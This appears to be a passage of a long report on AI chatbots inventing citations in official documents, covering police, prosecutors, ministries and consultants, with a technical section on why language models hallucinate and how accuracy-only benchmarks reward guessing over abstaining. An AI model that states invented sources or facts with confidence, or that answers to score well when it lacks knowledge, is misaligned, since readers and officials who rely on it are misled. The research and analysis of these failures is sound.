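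The broader definition has defenders. Global Partners Digital (2024), which had pressed the UN to ground its principles in human rights, welcomed the reference to a pluralistic information space but found some of the document's omissions disappointing. A good reason to prefer the broader definition is that if information integrity means accuracy alone, someone has to decide what is accurate, and a government that decides can use that power against its critics. Bot Populi similarly argues that governments and platform companies collude, so that regulators enforce the rules selectively and in the interests of those in power.

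The OECD heard related concerns when it consulted on its draft. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Note on OECD Draft Recommendation on Information Integrity* (2024) objected to the draft's definition of information integrity as the "result" of an information environment. It called this wording unusual, because many things can result from such an environment, and proposed "existence" instead. It also criticised the definition of information, as content that people use to "make sense of the world", as too grand. The OECD kept both phrases.

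The OECD was more accommodating on free expression. The draft had warned that laws against legal but harmful content could "limit" freedom of expression. The Centre for Law and Democracy replied that nearly all such laws do so, and that they should be judged on whether the limit is justified. The final text changes the wording to "unduly limit". It also says that public policies "can be" a tool for supporting reliable information, as the centre had asked, where the draft had said that they are one. Others may have made the same suggestions. The preamble also states that public policy on information integrity should not give governments more control over information, and that any intervention should be lawful, justified and proportionate.

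These safeguards address the fear that a government will police what other people say. They matter much less when a government checks its own documents, because requiring a ministry to open every source it cites does not restrict anyone's speech. The OECD's preamble recognises only that governments undermine information integrity when they create or amplify disinformation and engage in information manipulation. Both are deliberate by the OECD's definitions. The clause does not mention governments that spread misinformation, as a ministry does when it unknowingly publishes an invented reference.

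The centre also wanted the preamble to recognise laws that give people a right to see information held by public authorities, which it called an antidote to disinformation. This would help with such cases, because someone who wants to know how the Burman entry got into the draft would need earlier versions of the text and the department's correspondence, which people usually get through a right of access.

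### Public integrity and advice to officials

The OECD's 2017 *Recommendation on Public Integrity* is the main international text on the conduct of public bodies. The OECD defines public integrity as the "consistent alignment of, and adherence to, shared ethical values, principles and norms" that put the public interest before private interests in the public sector. The OECD (2026) reviewed the text and concluded that it needed no revision in the short to medium term, but named AI among the emerging challenges that have led countries to strengthen their rules. All OECD members follow the recommendation, as do Argentina, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Peru, but South Africa does not.

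The definition fits bribery and favouritism better than it fits invented references, because a drafter who pastes in a chatbot's bibliography usually gains only time. The recommendation's 13 principles apply more directly, because those on accountability require governments to have controls and risk management, outside oversight, and openness at every stage of making policy. A ministry with no procedure for checking its sources has a weakness in its controls, whatever its staff intended.

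Victoria's rules show a similar range. On integrity, the Victorian Public Sector Commission's code of conduct covers matters such as conflicts of interest and second jobs. But the state's Independent Broad-based Anti-corruption Commission (IBAC) applied a wider standard when it investigated how senior members of government had negotiated a pay agreement. It found that senior public servants had failed to act with integrity because they were not honest, open and transparent in their dealings, according to a circular from the Victorian Public Sector Commission (2026). Failing to tell colleagues that AI supplied a reference list, as happened in South Africa, is much closer to that kind of failure than to a conflict of interest.

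Principles at this level leave an official with little to act on. The OECD's *AI in fighting corruption and promoting public integrity* urges governments to go beyond broad directives and give more detailed guidance on using AI. The New Zealand government's *Misinformation, hallucinations and GenAI* does this for invented facts. It tells agencies that government must avoid contributing to misinformation by sharing inaccurate information, and that staff should never treat AI output as authoritative. It also works through an example close to the South African case, in which an official uses AI to learn about an unfamiliar policy topic and gets an answer that looks robust. The official should then:

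1. check that the sources cited are legitimate and appropriate
2. compare the information with credible sources, and with experts or the communities concerned
3. make sure that a manager knows about the use of AI
4. publish nothing until it has been "absolutely verified and approved"
5. tell readers that AI helped to produce the material and that they can challenge it.

According to the minister, the steps that went wrong in South Africa were checking sources and disclosing the use of AI. Nobody can verify a long policy paper completely, but the instructions are less clear about how much checking is enough, and they do not specify who should do it. New Zealand also suggests telling the AI system to answer "I do not know" when it is unsure. This is easy to try, but it helps only if the system can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

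IBAC has treated AI as an integrity matter since at least 2025, when it issued the guide *Integrity risks associated with artificial intelligence*. It is one of eight guides, including *How to build a pro-integrity culture in public sector organisations* (2025), meant to help agencies identify where corruption could arise and prevent it. In the IBAC podcast *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, the commission's analyst Bronson Harry divides the risks of AI into maladministration, cybercrime and fraud, and information management. He puts fabrication under information management, along with leaks of government data to outside companies. Harry warns that the "information integrity of the government" could suffer if staff do not read AI output critically.

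That is a surprising classification for an anti-corruption body to choose. Under maladministration, Harry describes officials who defer to an automated system as if it were all-knowing, and organisations in which this attitude stifles criticism. A department that publishes a chatbot's references without checking them has shown the same deference, so the case could equally well be classed as maladministration.

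Harry's practical advice is mostly about what agencies should read, starting with Australia's national framework for the assurance of AI in government, followed by Victoria's guideline on generative AI, the information commissioner's material and their own policies. Harry also advises agencies to consider the risks of any computer system that supports decisions, whether or not it counts as AI. Under the Victorian Government guideline, staff should use agency-approved tools ahead of public ones. OVIC's *Public statement use of personal information with ChatGPT*, from the state's information commissioner, says that officials should not use public chatbots for decisions or assessments that may have consequences for individuals, partly because the output may be inaccurate. Neither instruction would prevent an approved tool from putting an invented article into a policy paper.

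The most useful rule for dealing with a chatbot's invented references comes from a guide to working with consultants. IBAC's *Corruption risks when working with external consultants* (2025) tells officials to validate and scrutinise everything that consultants give them. This includes making sure the findings are accurate and complete, comparing them with existing results, and checking that they support the conclusions. IBAC recommends these checks because consultants have commercial interests and may deliberately mislead a client.

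## Whether fabrication harms integrity

A consultant who deliberately misleads a government client plainly lacks integrity. It is less obvious that integrity is at stake when a chatbot invents a footnote and nobody meant to mislead anyone. The footnote might be only a defect of quality, like a wrong total in a table, which the publisher corrects and readers forget. The argument that it also harms integrity has five premises:

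1. AI systems state invented specifics as fluently as true ones.
2. People rely on those specifics without fully checking them.
3. Public bodies owe people reasons that they can trace to evidence.
4. An invented source breaks that trace, even if the conclusion it supports is right.
5. Repeated breaks harm people beyond those whom the document directly misled.

If all five claims hold, an invented source harms information integrity, because readers can no longer rely on what a public body tells them or check it. It also harms public integrity, because the body has failed to account properly for a decision. Whether systems write fluently, whether people check and whether the harm spreads are questions of fact. The duty to give reasons is a norm that is stricter in some countries than in others, and the claim about broken traces depends mainly on what citations are for.

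### Fluent inventions and missing checks

An invented source can have nearly every feature of a real one. In the English High Court case *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two judges dealt with lawyers' actual or suspected use of AI. A barrister for a man seeking temporary housing had cited a case called *El Gendi* and summarised its supposed ruling. The case does not exist, and the reference number given for it, [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Anyone who searched a database for that number would have found a genuine judgment, and would have had to look at it to see that it was a different case.

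Fluency does damage largely because readers don't discount it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge how likely language models' answers were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The models tested are now old, but the finding is about how readers judge answers. Hedged wording can help. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that when an AI system's answers to medical questions were worded with first-person doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right.

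Even so, a chatbot's hedge about a reference does not protect the readers of a policy paper, because an official who copies the reference into a footnote does not copy the hedge. The premise about fluency is therefore easier to defend as a claim about finished documents than as a claim about AI systems.

Before chatbots existed, authors were already citing papers they had not read. *Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) examined some 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper. It found 196 misprinted citations but only 45 different misprints, which suggests that most of these authors had copied the reference from somebody else's list. From that ratio (45/196, or 23 per cent), it estimated that only about a fifth of citing authors had read the original. This estimate is rough, because someone can read a paper and still copy its reference from another list.

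The local Safety Advisory Group banned supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from the club's November 2025 match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had advised the group that the match was high risk, and their advice mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. This claim was even easier to check than a journal article, since a look at West Ham's past fixtures would have shown that it was false.

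In January, the chief inspector of constabulary reported to the home secretary on the inspection she had ordered (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). According to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the advice, including the invented match and an exaggerated account of disorder in Amsterdam in 2024. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told members of parliament that the match came from a Google search and that the force had not used AI. He then apologised and admitted that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot.

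Copilot produced the invented match, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam had also begun as a Copilot query. According to the report, as quoted by This is The Coast, senior officers repeated the inaccurate information to the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. In the Commons debate on the findings, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the committee's speaker said that the force had not authorised the use of Copilot at the time. The committee was more surprised that nobody had compared the information, whatever its origin, with other sources.

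Cases like this show that checks can fail at several levels of an organisation, but they can't be used to estimate how often checks fail. Invented sources that officials catch before publication seldom make the news, so in nearly all known cases the checks failed.

Deciding who is to blame for a fabrication does not undo the damage. The Safety Advisory Group was misled by a match that nobody had played, and it would have been just as misled if an officer had invented the match. Many people conclude from such cases that the fault lies with careless humans and that the software is irrelevant. The High Court largely agrees about responsibility, holding that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, just as they must when they rely on a trainee's work or an internet search.

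The carelessness is also predictable, so managers are responsible for guarding against it. The High Court called on heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had. A police force whose officers can use Copilot on work computers is in a similar position, because a rule that leaves all the checking to one busy officer will sometimes fail.

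### The duty to give reasons

The duty to give reasons is unusually strict in American administrative law. A federal agency's action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained", and a court may consider only the reasons that the agency gave at the time, not better ones that lawyers supply later. This rule was central to *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided on 19 August 2026.

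The case concerned grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, for which Congress had set aside $101 million that year. In June HHS, the US health department, published notices inviting applications on new terms. Recipients would have to promote abstinence and "body literacy", which means, roughly, knowing how a healthy body works. HHS also ended nearly all existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

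The notices cited seven articles in support of body literacy. According to a declaration that the plaintiffs filed with their motion, five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and if they do not exist, they are fabrications. The other three were absent from the journals named, although articles with similar titles had appeared in quite different journals. These three are harder to classify. A citation is a distortion if a drafter or an AI tool attached the wrong journal to a genuine article, which a patient reader could still find by its title, but it is a fabrication if the similar title is a coincidence and the cited article does not exist.

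The court gave these citations little weight. Judge Christopher Cooper described them as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", in one sentence on page 46 of a 61-page opinion, and quoted the declaration in support. Cooper blocked the new policy mainly for other reasons:

- HHS had not defined important terms, such as the "normalization" of teenage sexual activity.
- Several requirements seemed to contradict the evidence or to ignore what Congress had asked for.
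- HHS had changed its policy without properly acknowledging or explaining the change.

The judge would very probably have reached the same result if every citation had been genuine. The ruling is also preliminary, and the government had offered little in reply to the plaintiffs' evidence.

Press coverage made the citations sound more important than they were to the ruling. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) presented the injunction as a ruling that HHS had based its new terms on apparently nonexistent research, but that was one of the judge's many observations. The headline is also misleading, because the judge declined to restore the existing grants while the case continues.

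The fake citations matter in one respect to the court's reasoning, which is that they bear on how little evidence there was for body literacy. HHS cited seven articles, but nobody can find five of them, so it had at most two to rely on. Because of the rule against later justifications, HHS could not replace the missing articles with better ones and defend the same notices. The experts now replacing the invented citations in South Africa's draft policy face no such rule.

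The duty is weaker elsewhere. No general rule requires a ministry to cite research in a consultation paper, and a police force's advice to a safety panel may never be public. For most purposes, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that a public body that chooses to cite a source is telling readers where they can check its claims. If the source does not exist, the body has told them something false, whether or not it was required to cite a source.

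### When the conclusion is right anyway

Some people will say that an invented source does no real harm if the decision would have been the same without it. Their best example comes from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. The written record of the decision cited a 2024 Court of Appeal case, *R v J*, three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the CPS did not disclose the record to the boy's lawyers until 7 October, 13 days before the court hearing. The lawyers then discovered that the cited case did not exist.

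The judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), does not mention AI. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search, whereas the CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. The citation therefore probably came from AI, but this has not been established.

The prosecutor explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, which the House of Lords decided in 2009. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether the legal principles in the record were correct, whatever their source. The boy's barrister accepted that several of them were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the rest.

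That settles whether the decision was lawful, but not whether anyone could trace the reasons for it. For more than five months, the official record rested partly on a case that nobody could read. When the prosecutor named a real case instead, the boy's lawyers argued that the principles she relied on were not in that one either. The judges did not need to resolve this because they could work out the law themselves, but most people who receive an official decision cannot. They depend on the citation to find out whether the official had good grounds or just happened to be right, like the AI assistant that guessed the number of beds in a clinic.

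Brian Flanagan, a law professor at Maynooth University, told the Guardian that such a failure "takes on a different aspect" when the professional works for the state, because the state has immense power. Unlike a client dissatisfied with a law firm, a defendant cannot choose a different prosecutor.

In *Ayinde*, the High Court listed seven considerations likely to affect how a court responds to false material. The effect on the case is only one, and others include the time and money the other side has spent and whether the court received an immediate, full and truthful explanation. In practice, judges have been less demanding. Rose found no sign that the judges in the boy's case planned any action over the citation.

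The CPS had already cited two nonexistent cases in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that its junior barrister repeated the citations from the CPS's own grounds in another document, and that nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. Again, nothing indicated that the judge had applied the guidance in *Ayinde*. The appeals failed, and the judge found that the false citations had not affected his decision, because they came to light before the hearing.

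The Australian government also maintained that the substance of a review had survived its fabrications. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. The review, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. An academic who studies welfare alerted a journalist. When the journalist's questions reached the department, a deputy secretary wrote to Deloitte that the allegations were serious and demanded an answer the same day, according to correspondence the department released.

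A spokesman for the department later said that the substance of the review stood and that its recommendations had not changed. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". Both claims are too strong. An invented paper does not make a recommendation wrong, particularly if the recommendation rests on interviews or on tests of the computer system. But unchanged recommendations do not show that the substance stands. To show that, someone would have to remove every invented source and check what still supports each recommendation.

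Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 (US$63,000), according to CFO Dive, which is about 22 per cent of the contract's original value. Summaries of the affair often misstate the refund. Fortune's figure of US$290,000 was the price of the whole report, about A$440,000. A partial refund is a normal remedy for poor-quality work, and Deloitte also apologised to the head of the department (Deloitte (2025)). This would have been enough if fabrication were only a defect of quality, but both remedies were directed at the client, and the refund does nothing for jobseekers or their advocates who relied on the review.

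### Human citation errors

People miscited sources long before they had AI. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the sources cited for them. About 17 per cent of the citations were inaccurate, and about 8 per cent had a major error, such as a source that did not support the statement at all.

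Nearly all of these are what this reference calls distortions, because the checkers had a real source to open. People have also cited sources that do not exist, sometimes by accident. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing (2017) traced one such source, "The art of writing a scientific article", to a publisher's formatting template, where it was a made-up example. Nearly 400 papers had cited it, apparently because many authors had used the template and forgotten to delete the example.

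These findings considerably weaken any claim that AI has corrupted a reliable system. When a medical paper cites a real trial for a result the trial did not produce, readers cannot trace the claim to evidence, just as they cannot with an invented reference. Such a miscitation can do more harm than an invented reference for a claim that everybody accepts. If the argument about integrity is sound, it also applies to serious human miscitation.

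Fabrication is one of several ways to harm public integrity. Ordinary miscitation is another, but readers can recover from it more easily. Someone who opens a misquoted article can see what it found and correct the mistake, while someone looking for an invented article may search for hours before concluding that it does not exist. A high error rate in a notorious case, such as five in seven in the HHS notices, is not evidence that AI is worse than people on average, because the plaintiffs were looking for faults, whereas the medical studies generally took samples.

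### Harm to people who were not misled

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) make the most developed argument that small AI errors harm society as a whole, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output that contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Unlike disinformation, careless speech does not require an intent to deceive. Each error may be too subtle for the reader to notice and too small to justify a lawsuit. They argue that such errors accumulate over time and degrade what a society knows, with particular risks for science, education and the shared facts on which democracy depends. They also expect knowledge to become more uniform, since many people now ask a few similar systems their questions.

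The argument resembles the case for regulating pollution, where no single exhaust pipe measurably damages a city's air, and it also needs measurement. Air-quality monitors can show whether pollution is rising, but there is no equally simple way to measure the degradation of knowledge, and people also correct errors. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell predict a cumulative effect but do not measure it.

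Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also propose that the law should require companies that provide language models to reduce careless speech and align their models more closely with the truth. They found only limited duties of this kind in European law, mostly confined to particular sectors. The objection that officials should not be arbiters of truth is strongest here, because a regulator that can penalise a company for untrue answers has to decide which answers are true, including on subjects where governments have an interest. Wachter and her colleagues want open, democratic processes to determine what the duty requires, which would reduce the danger but not remove it, since majorities can be wrong too.

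A duty not to cite nonexistent sources avoids most of this difficulty. Opponents and supporters of abstinence programmes can check a journal volume and agree that an article is not in it, but they are less likely to agree on whether a real article is good evidence. In the American grants case, Judge Cooper wrote that HHS was "perfectly entitled to formulate its own views" on teenage pregnancy, as long as it explained them and stayed within the law. Cooper still had to assess the quality of evidence, for instance by accepting, on the evidence available so far, that abstinence-only programmes are generally ineffective.

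Invented sources also waste people's time, which is easier to demonstrate than a decline in knowledge. Suppose a drafter skips a ten-minute check of a reference, and 200 people who want to comment on the policy then spend ten minutes each looking for it. Together they lose more than 33 hours, even if none of them believes the false claim. If enough documents contain such references, careful readers will start to check genuine ones as well, and honest authors will find it harder to persuade anyone quickly.

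Loss of trust is the wider harm that officials and judges mention most. In *Ayinde*, the High Court warned of "serious implications" for public confidence in the justice system if people misuse AI. It also endorsed another judge's view that courts must be able to rely without question on the integrity of the lawyers who appear before them. The judges know well how courts work, but they cited no survey, and their statements are not findings about public opinion.

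Experiments give some support to the idea that distrust spreads. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on failures in government services. Participants learned about a failure by an AI system or a person, then judged how likely another system or person was to fail. They generalised more from the AI failures, apparently because they saw AI systems as more alike than people. If the effect carries over to invented references, a department with a well-tested AI tool may lose credibility because another department's chatbot invented some.

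Surveys suggest that people can also blame the sources that an AI system misrepresents. In research by Ipsos for the BBC in 2025, about four in ten British adults said that errors in an AI summary of the news would make them trust the original news source less, even though that source had done nothing wrong. A journal could suffer in a similar way if its name appears on an invented article. However, people's predictions about their own reactions are weak evidence of how they will behave.

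None of this research measured trust in a public body before and after it published an invented source. Most experiments record a reaction minutes after someone reads a short description. To show a lasting effect, researchers would have to follow opinion over years and separate the effect of the fabrications from everything else that changes people's view of a government, including the decisions themselves. The ban on Maccabi supporters, for example, was bitterly controversial for reasons that had little to do with Copilot.

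Lower trust is not always a harm either. If a department does not check its sources, people who trust it less have become better informed. Lower trust harms departments that do check their sources when the public cannot tell them apart from those that don't. Readers who have no practical way to check a document have to rely on its general reputation, which can be better or worse than the document deserves. This explains how people can trust AI output too much, as the experiments on explanations suggest, and too little after a scandal.

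Current evidence supports the fifth premise well for wasted effort and for blame wrongly placed on sources. A lasting decline in public trust is plausible but unproven. The argument does not depend on such a decline, because it requires only some harm to people who were not misled.

### Whether integrity requires intent

The final objection is that fabrication does harm, but that "integrity" is the wrong word because a breach of integrity requires bad intent. Public bodies have relied on something like this view. Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* quotes West Midlands Police as saying that the inspectorate's preliminary review recognised the "unintentional nature" of the force's errors. The Law Gazette reports that the CPS stressed in the extradition appeal that it had not intended to mislead the court.

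English law requires a guilty state of mind for the most serious consequences. A lawyer who puts false material before a court commits contempt only if they know it is false or have no honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. Perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, requires an intention to interfere with justice.

Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and the Bar Council's guidance on AI treats even inadvertent misleading as incompetent and grossly negligent. The High Court said that placing false citations before a court will probably breach at least one professional rule and justify a referral to the regulator, and that a public reprimand alone will rarely be enough. In *Wingate v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that integrity is a broader standard than honesty, and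 that a solicitor who recklessly but not dishonestly allows a court to be misled can lack integrity.

As in the American rule on research misconduct, recklessness depends on knowing the risk. A lawyer would struggle to plead ignorance since the High Court described the risks of legal research with AI as "now well known" in June 2025. Police officers have no equivalent judgment addressed to them, but they have disciplinary rules. Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation* reports that the Independent Office for Police Conduct is investigating Guildford, who has since left the force, for gross misconduct, and that three other officers are also under investigation. The outcome may show how far a chief officer has to answer for information that subordinates took from a chatbot.

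Intent therefore affects how much blame a person deserves more than whether integrity has suffered. A fabrication in an official document always harms information integrity, but it breaches public integrity only if someone also neglected a duty. Suppose an official checks a reference against a reputable database, finds it there, and learns a year later that the database had copied a fabricated entry. Information integrity has suffered, because readers of the official's report have lost the link to the evidence. But the official did what a reasonable person would do, so it would be unfair to say that public integrity had failed unless the department's wider controls were poor.

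Officials can add to that breach after the fabrication comes to light. Guildford gave a parliamentary committee incorrect evidence about AI, which the home secretary counted among the force's misleading communications (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the boy's case, the prosecutor's statement was meant to clear up the false citation but left the judges dissatisfied. In both cases, the people entitled to an explanation had to question the first one they received, even though the public body already knew something was wrong and had every reason to check.

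## Why language models fabricate, and whether they must

How much blame anyone deserves for a fabrication depends partly on whether people could have predicted and prevented it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation that bears on both. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

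Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers adjust this base model to give useful and accurate answers. Kalai and his colleagues argue that pretraining creates the tendency to fabricate, and that post-training fails to remove it because the usual tests reward guessing.

### Generating text and judging it

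To generate only valid text, a model must, in effect, be able to tell valid text from invalid. A model that does this badly will also generate errors, and the theorem gives a lower bound on how many.

The argument starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts (V) and errors (E). For invented facts, E contains every text with at least one plausible falsehood. The two groups contain |V| and |E| texts. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability, so the result does not depend on bad training data. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text from E.

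The next step uses the model as a judge. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones drawn from p and half are errors picked at random from E. The model accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The share of texts that it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability that p gives to the same texts. It is a weak measure of calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the totals differed much, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

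The proof takes the two kinds of misjudgement separately:

- **Accepting an error.** The model gives each error it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misjudgement rate.
- **Rejecting valid texts.** These texts have some total probability in the training distribution, and a calibrated model gives about the same total to everything it rejects. The valid texts among them can absorb at most |V|/|E| of that total, so errors get the rest.

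Suppose a base model states the birthdays of 1,000 people it has learned nothing about. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V contains 1,000 statements and E contains 364,000. The model gives each statement an equal probability of 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold. It therefore rejects every statement, including the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5 and δ is zero. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73 per cent.

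Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. A good model misjudges few misspellings, so the bound is close to zero, and in practice models rarely misspell words.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

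The model gets wrong the facts that the training text leaves out, not the ones that appear once. The share of facts that appear once indicates how much the text leaves out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample belong to people who come up only once, about a fifth of further birthdays will probably belong to people who have not come up at all. A calibrated base model still produces dates for those people, and nearly all of the dates are wrong.

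The exact bound subtracts several corrections from the share of facts that appear once (sr):

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability. For a perfectly calibrated model with an sr of 20 per cent, the minimum error rate is 18.0 per cent after 100 million examples, but only 7.7 per cent after a million. The figure of 20 per cent is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

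Tests on real models fit the idea that models are more likely to fabricate obscure facts. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, grouped factual questions by the popularity of their subjects. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a hallucination rate of 89 per cent in its worst group and 32 per cent in its best, with errors concentrated on rare subjects.

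The birthday result explains invented references less well. Kalai and colleagues point out that people usually mention a publication in several places, such as CVs, web pages and other articles, so few references should appear only once. They suggest that the cause may be that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The general theorem still applies, because a model that cannot distinguish real titles from invented ones will generate some invented ones, whatever the reason. The article by Burman and Sewpersadh is an example if, as the minister believes, an AI tool invented it.

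### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training reduces fabrication, but developers choose and adjust models partly by their scores on benchmarks, most of which favour guessing over abstaining. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

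If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess, with a 30 per cent chance of being right, scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points on average, and the model does better by abstaining. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. The table shows the average scores of this guess and of a fairly safe answer under different penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Score if 30% likely to be right | Score if 80% likely to be right |
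|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how freely it guesses to the size of the penalty.

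Accuracy scores can mislead, as results for two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Even a small penalty for errors would reverse the order.

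The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish how much fabrication the scoring causes. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations affect models only through how developers use the scores, and developers can also choose to give up some accuracy. The best test would be to train the same model with and without a penalty. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with several versions of a penalised reward and found no consistent gains from the changes they tried, but they used only 504 training questions, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

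### Evidence from inside models

The statistical argument leaves out the model's internal workings. Researchers who study those workings have found signals of whether a model can answer a question, so missing knowledge only partly explains fabrication.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. In each model, they found one pattern of activity that was common when the model could recall facts about a subject, and another that was common when it could not. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smaller Gemma model, it refused nearly every question about unfamiliar subjects and one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent details about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

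Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They divided the model's activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record", and seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group, which allows the model to answer.

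The researchers tested this by asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude did not recognise the name and declined to answer. When they strengthened the "known answer" features, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features and asked about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty.

In one example, researchers asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. This is a distortion, because the paper exists. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude had apparently answered because it recognised his name, without knowing a paper he had written. Models may invent articles in real journals for a similar reason, since they can recognise a journal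 without having learned its contents.

These examples are selected successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The features they identified are probably only part of the mechanism.

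Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, testing ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights each, on three sets of questions. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a reply such as "I don't know". The stronger tendency matched what the model then did 97.6 per cent of the time. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity contained information that distinguished these from answerable ones.

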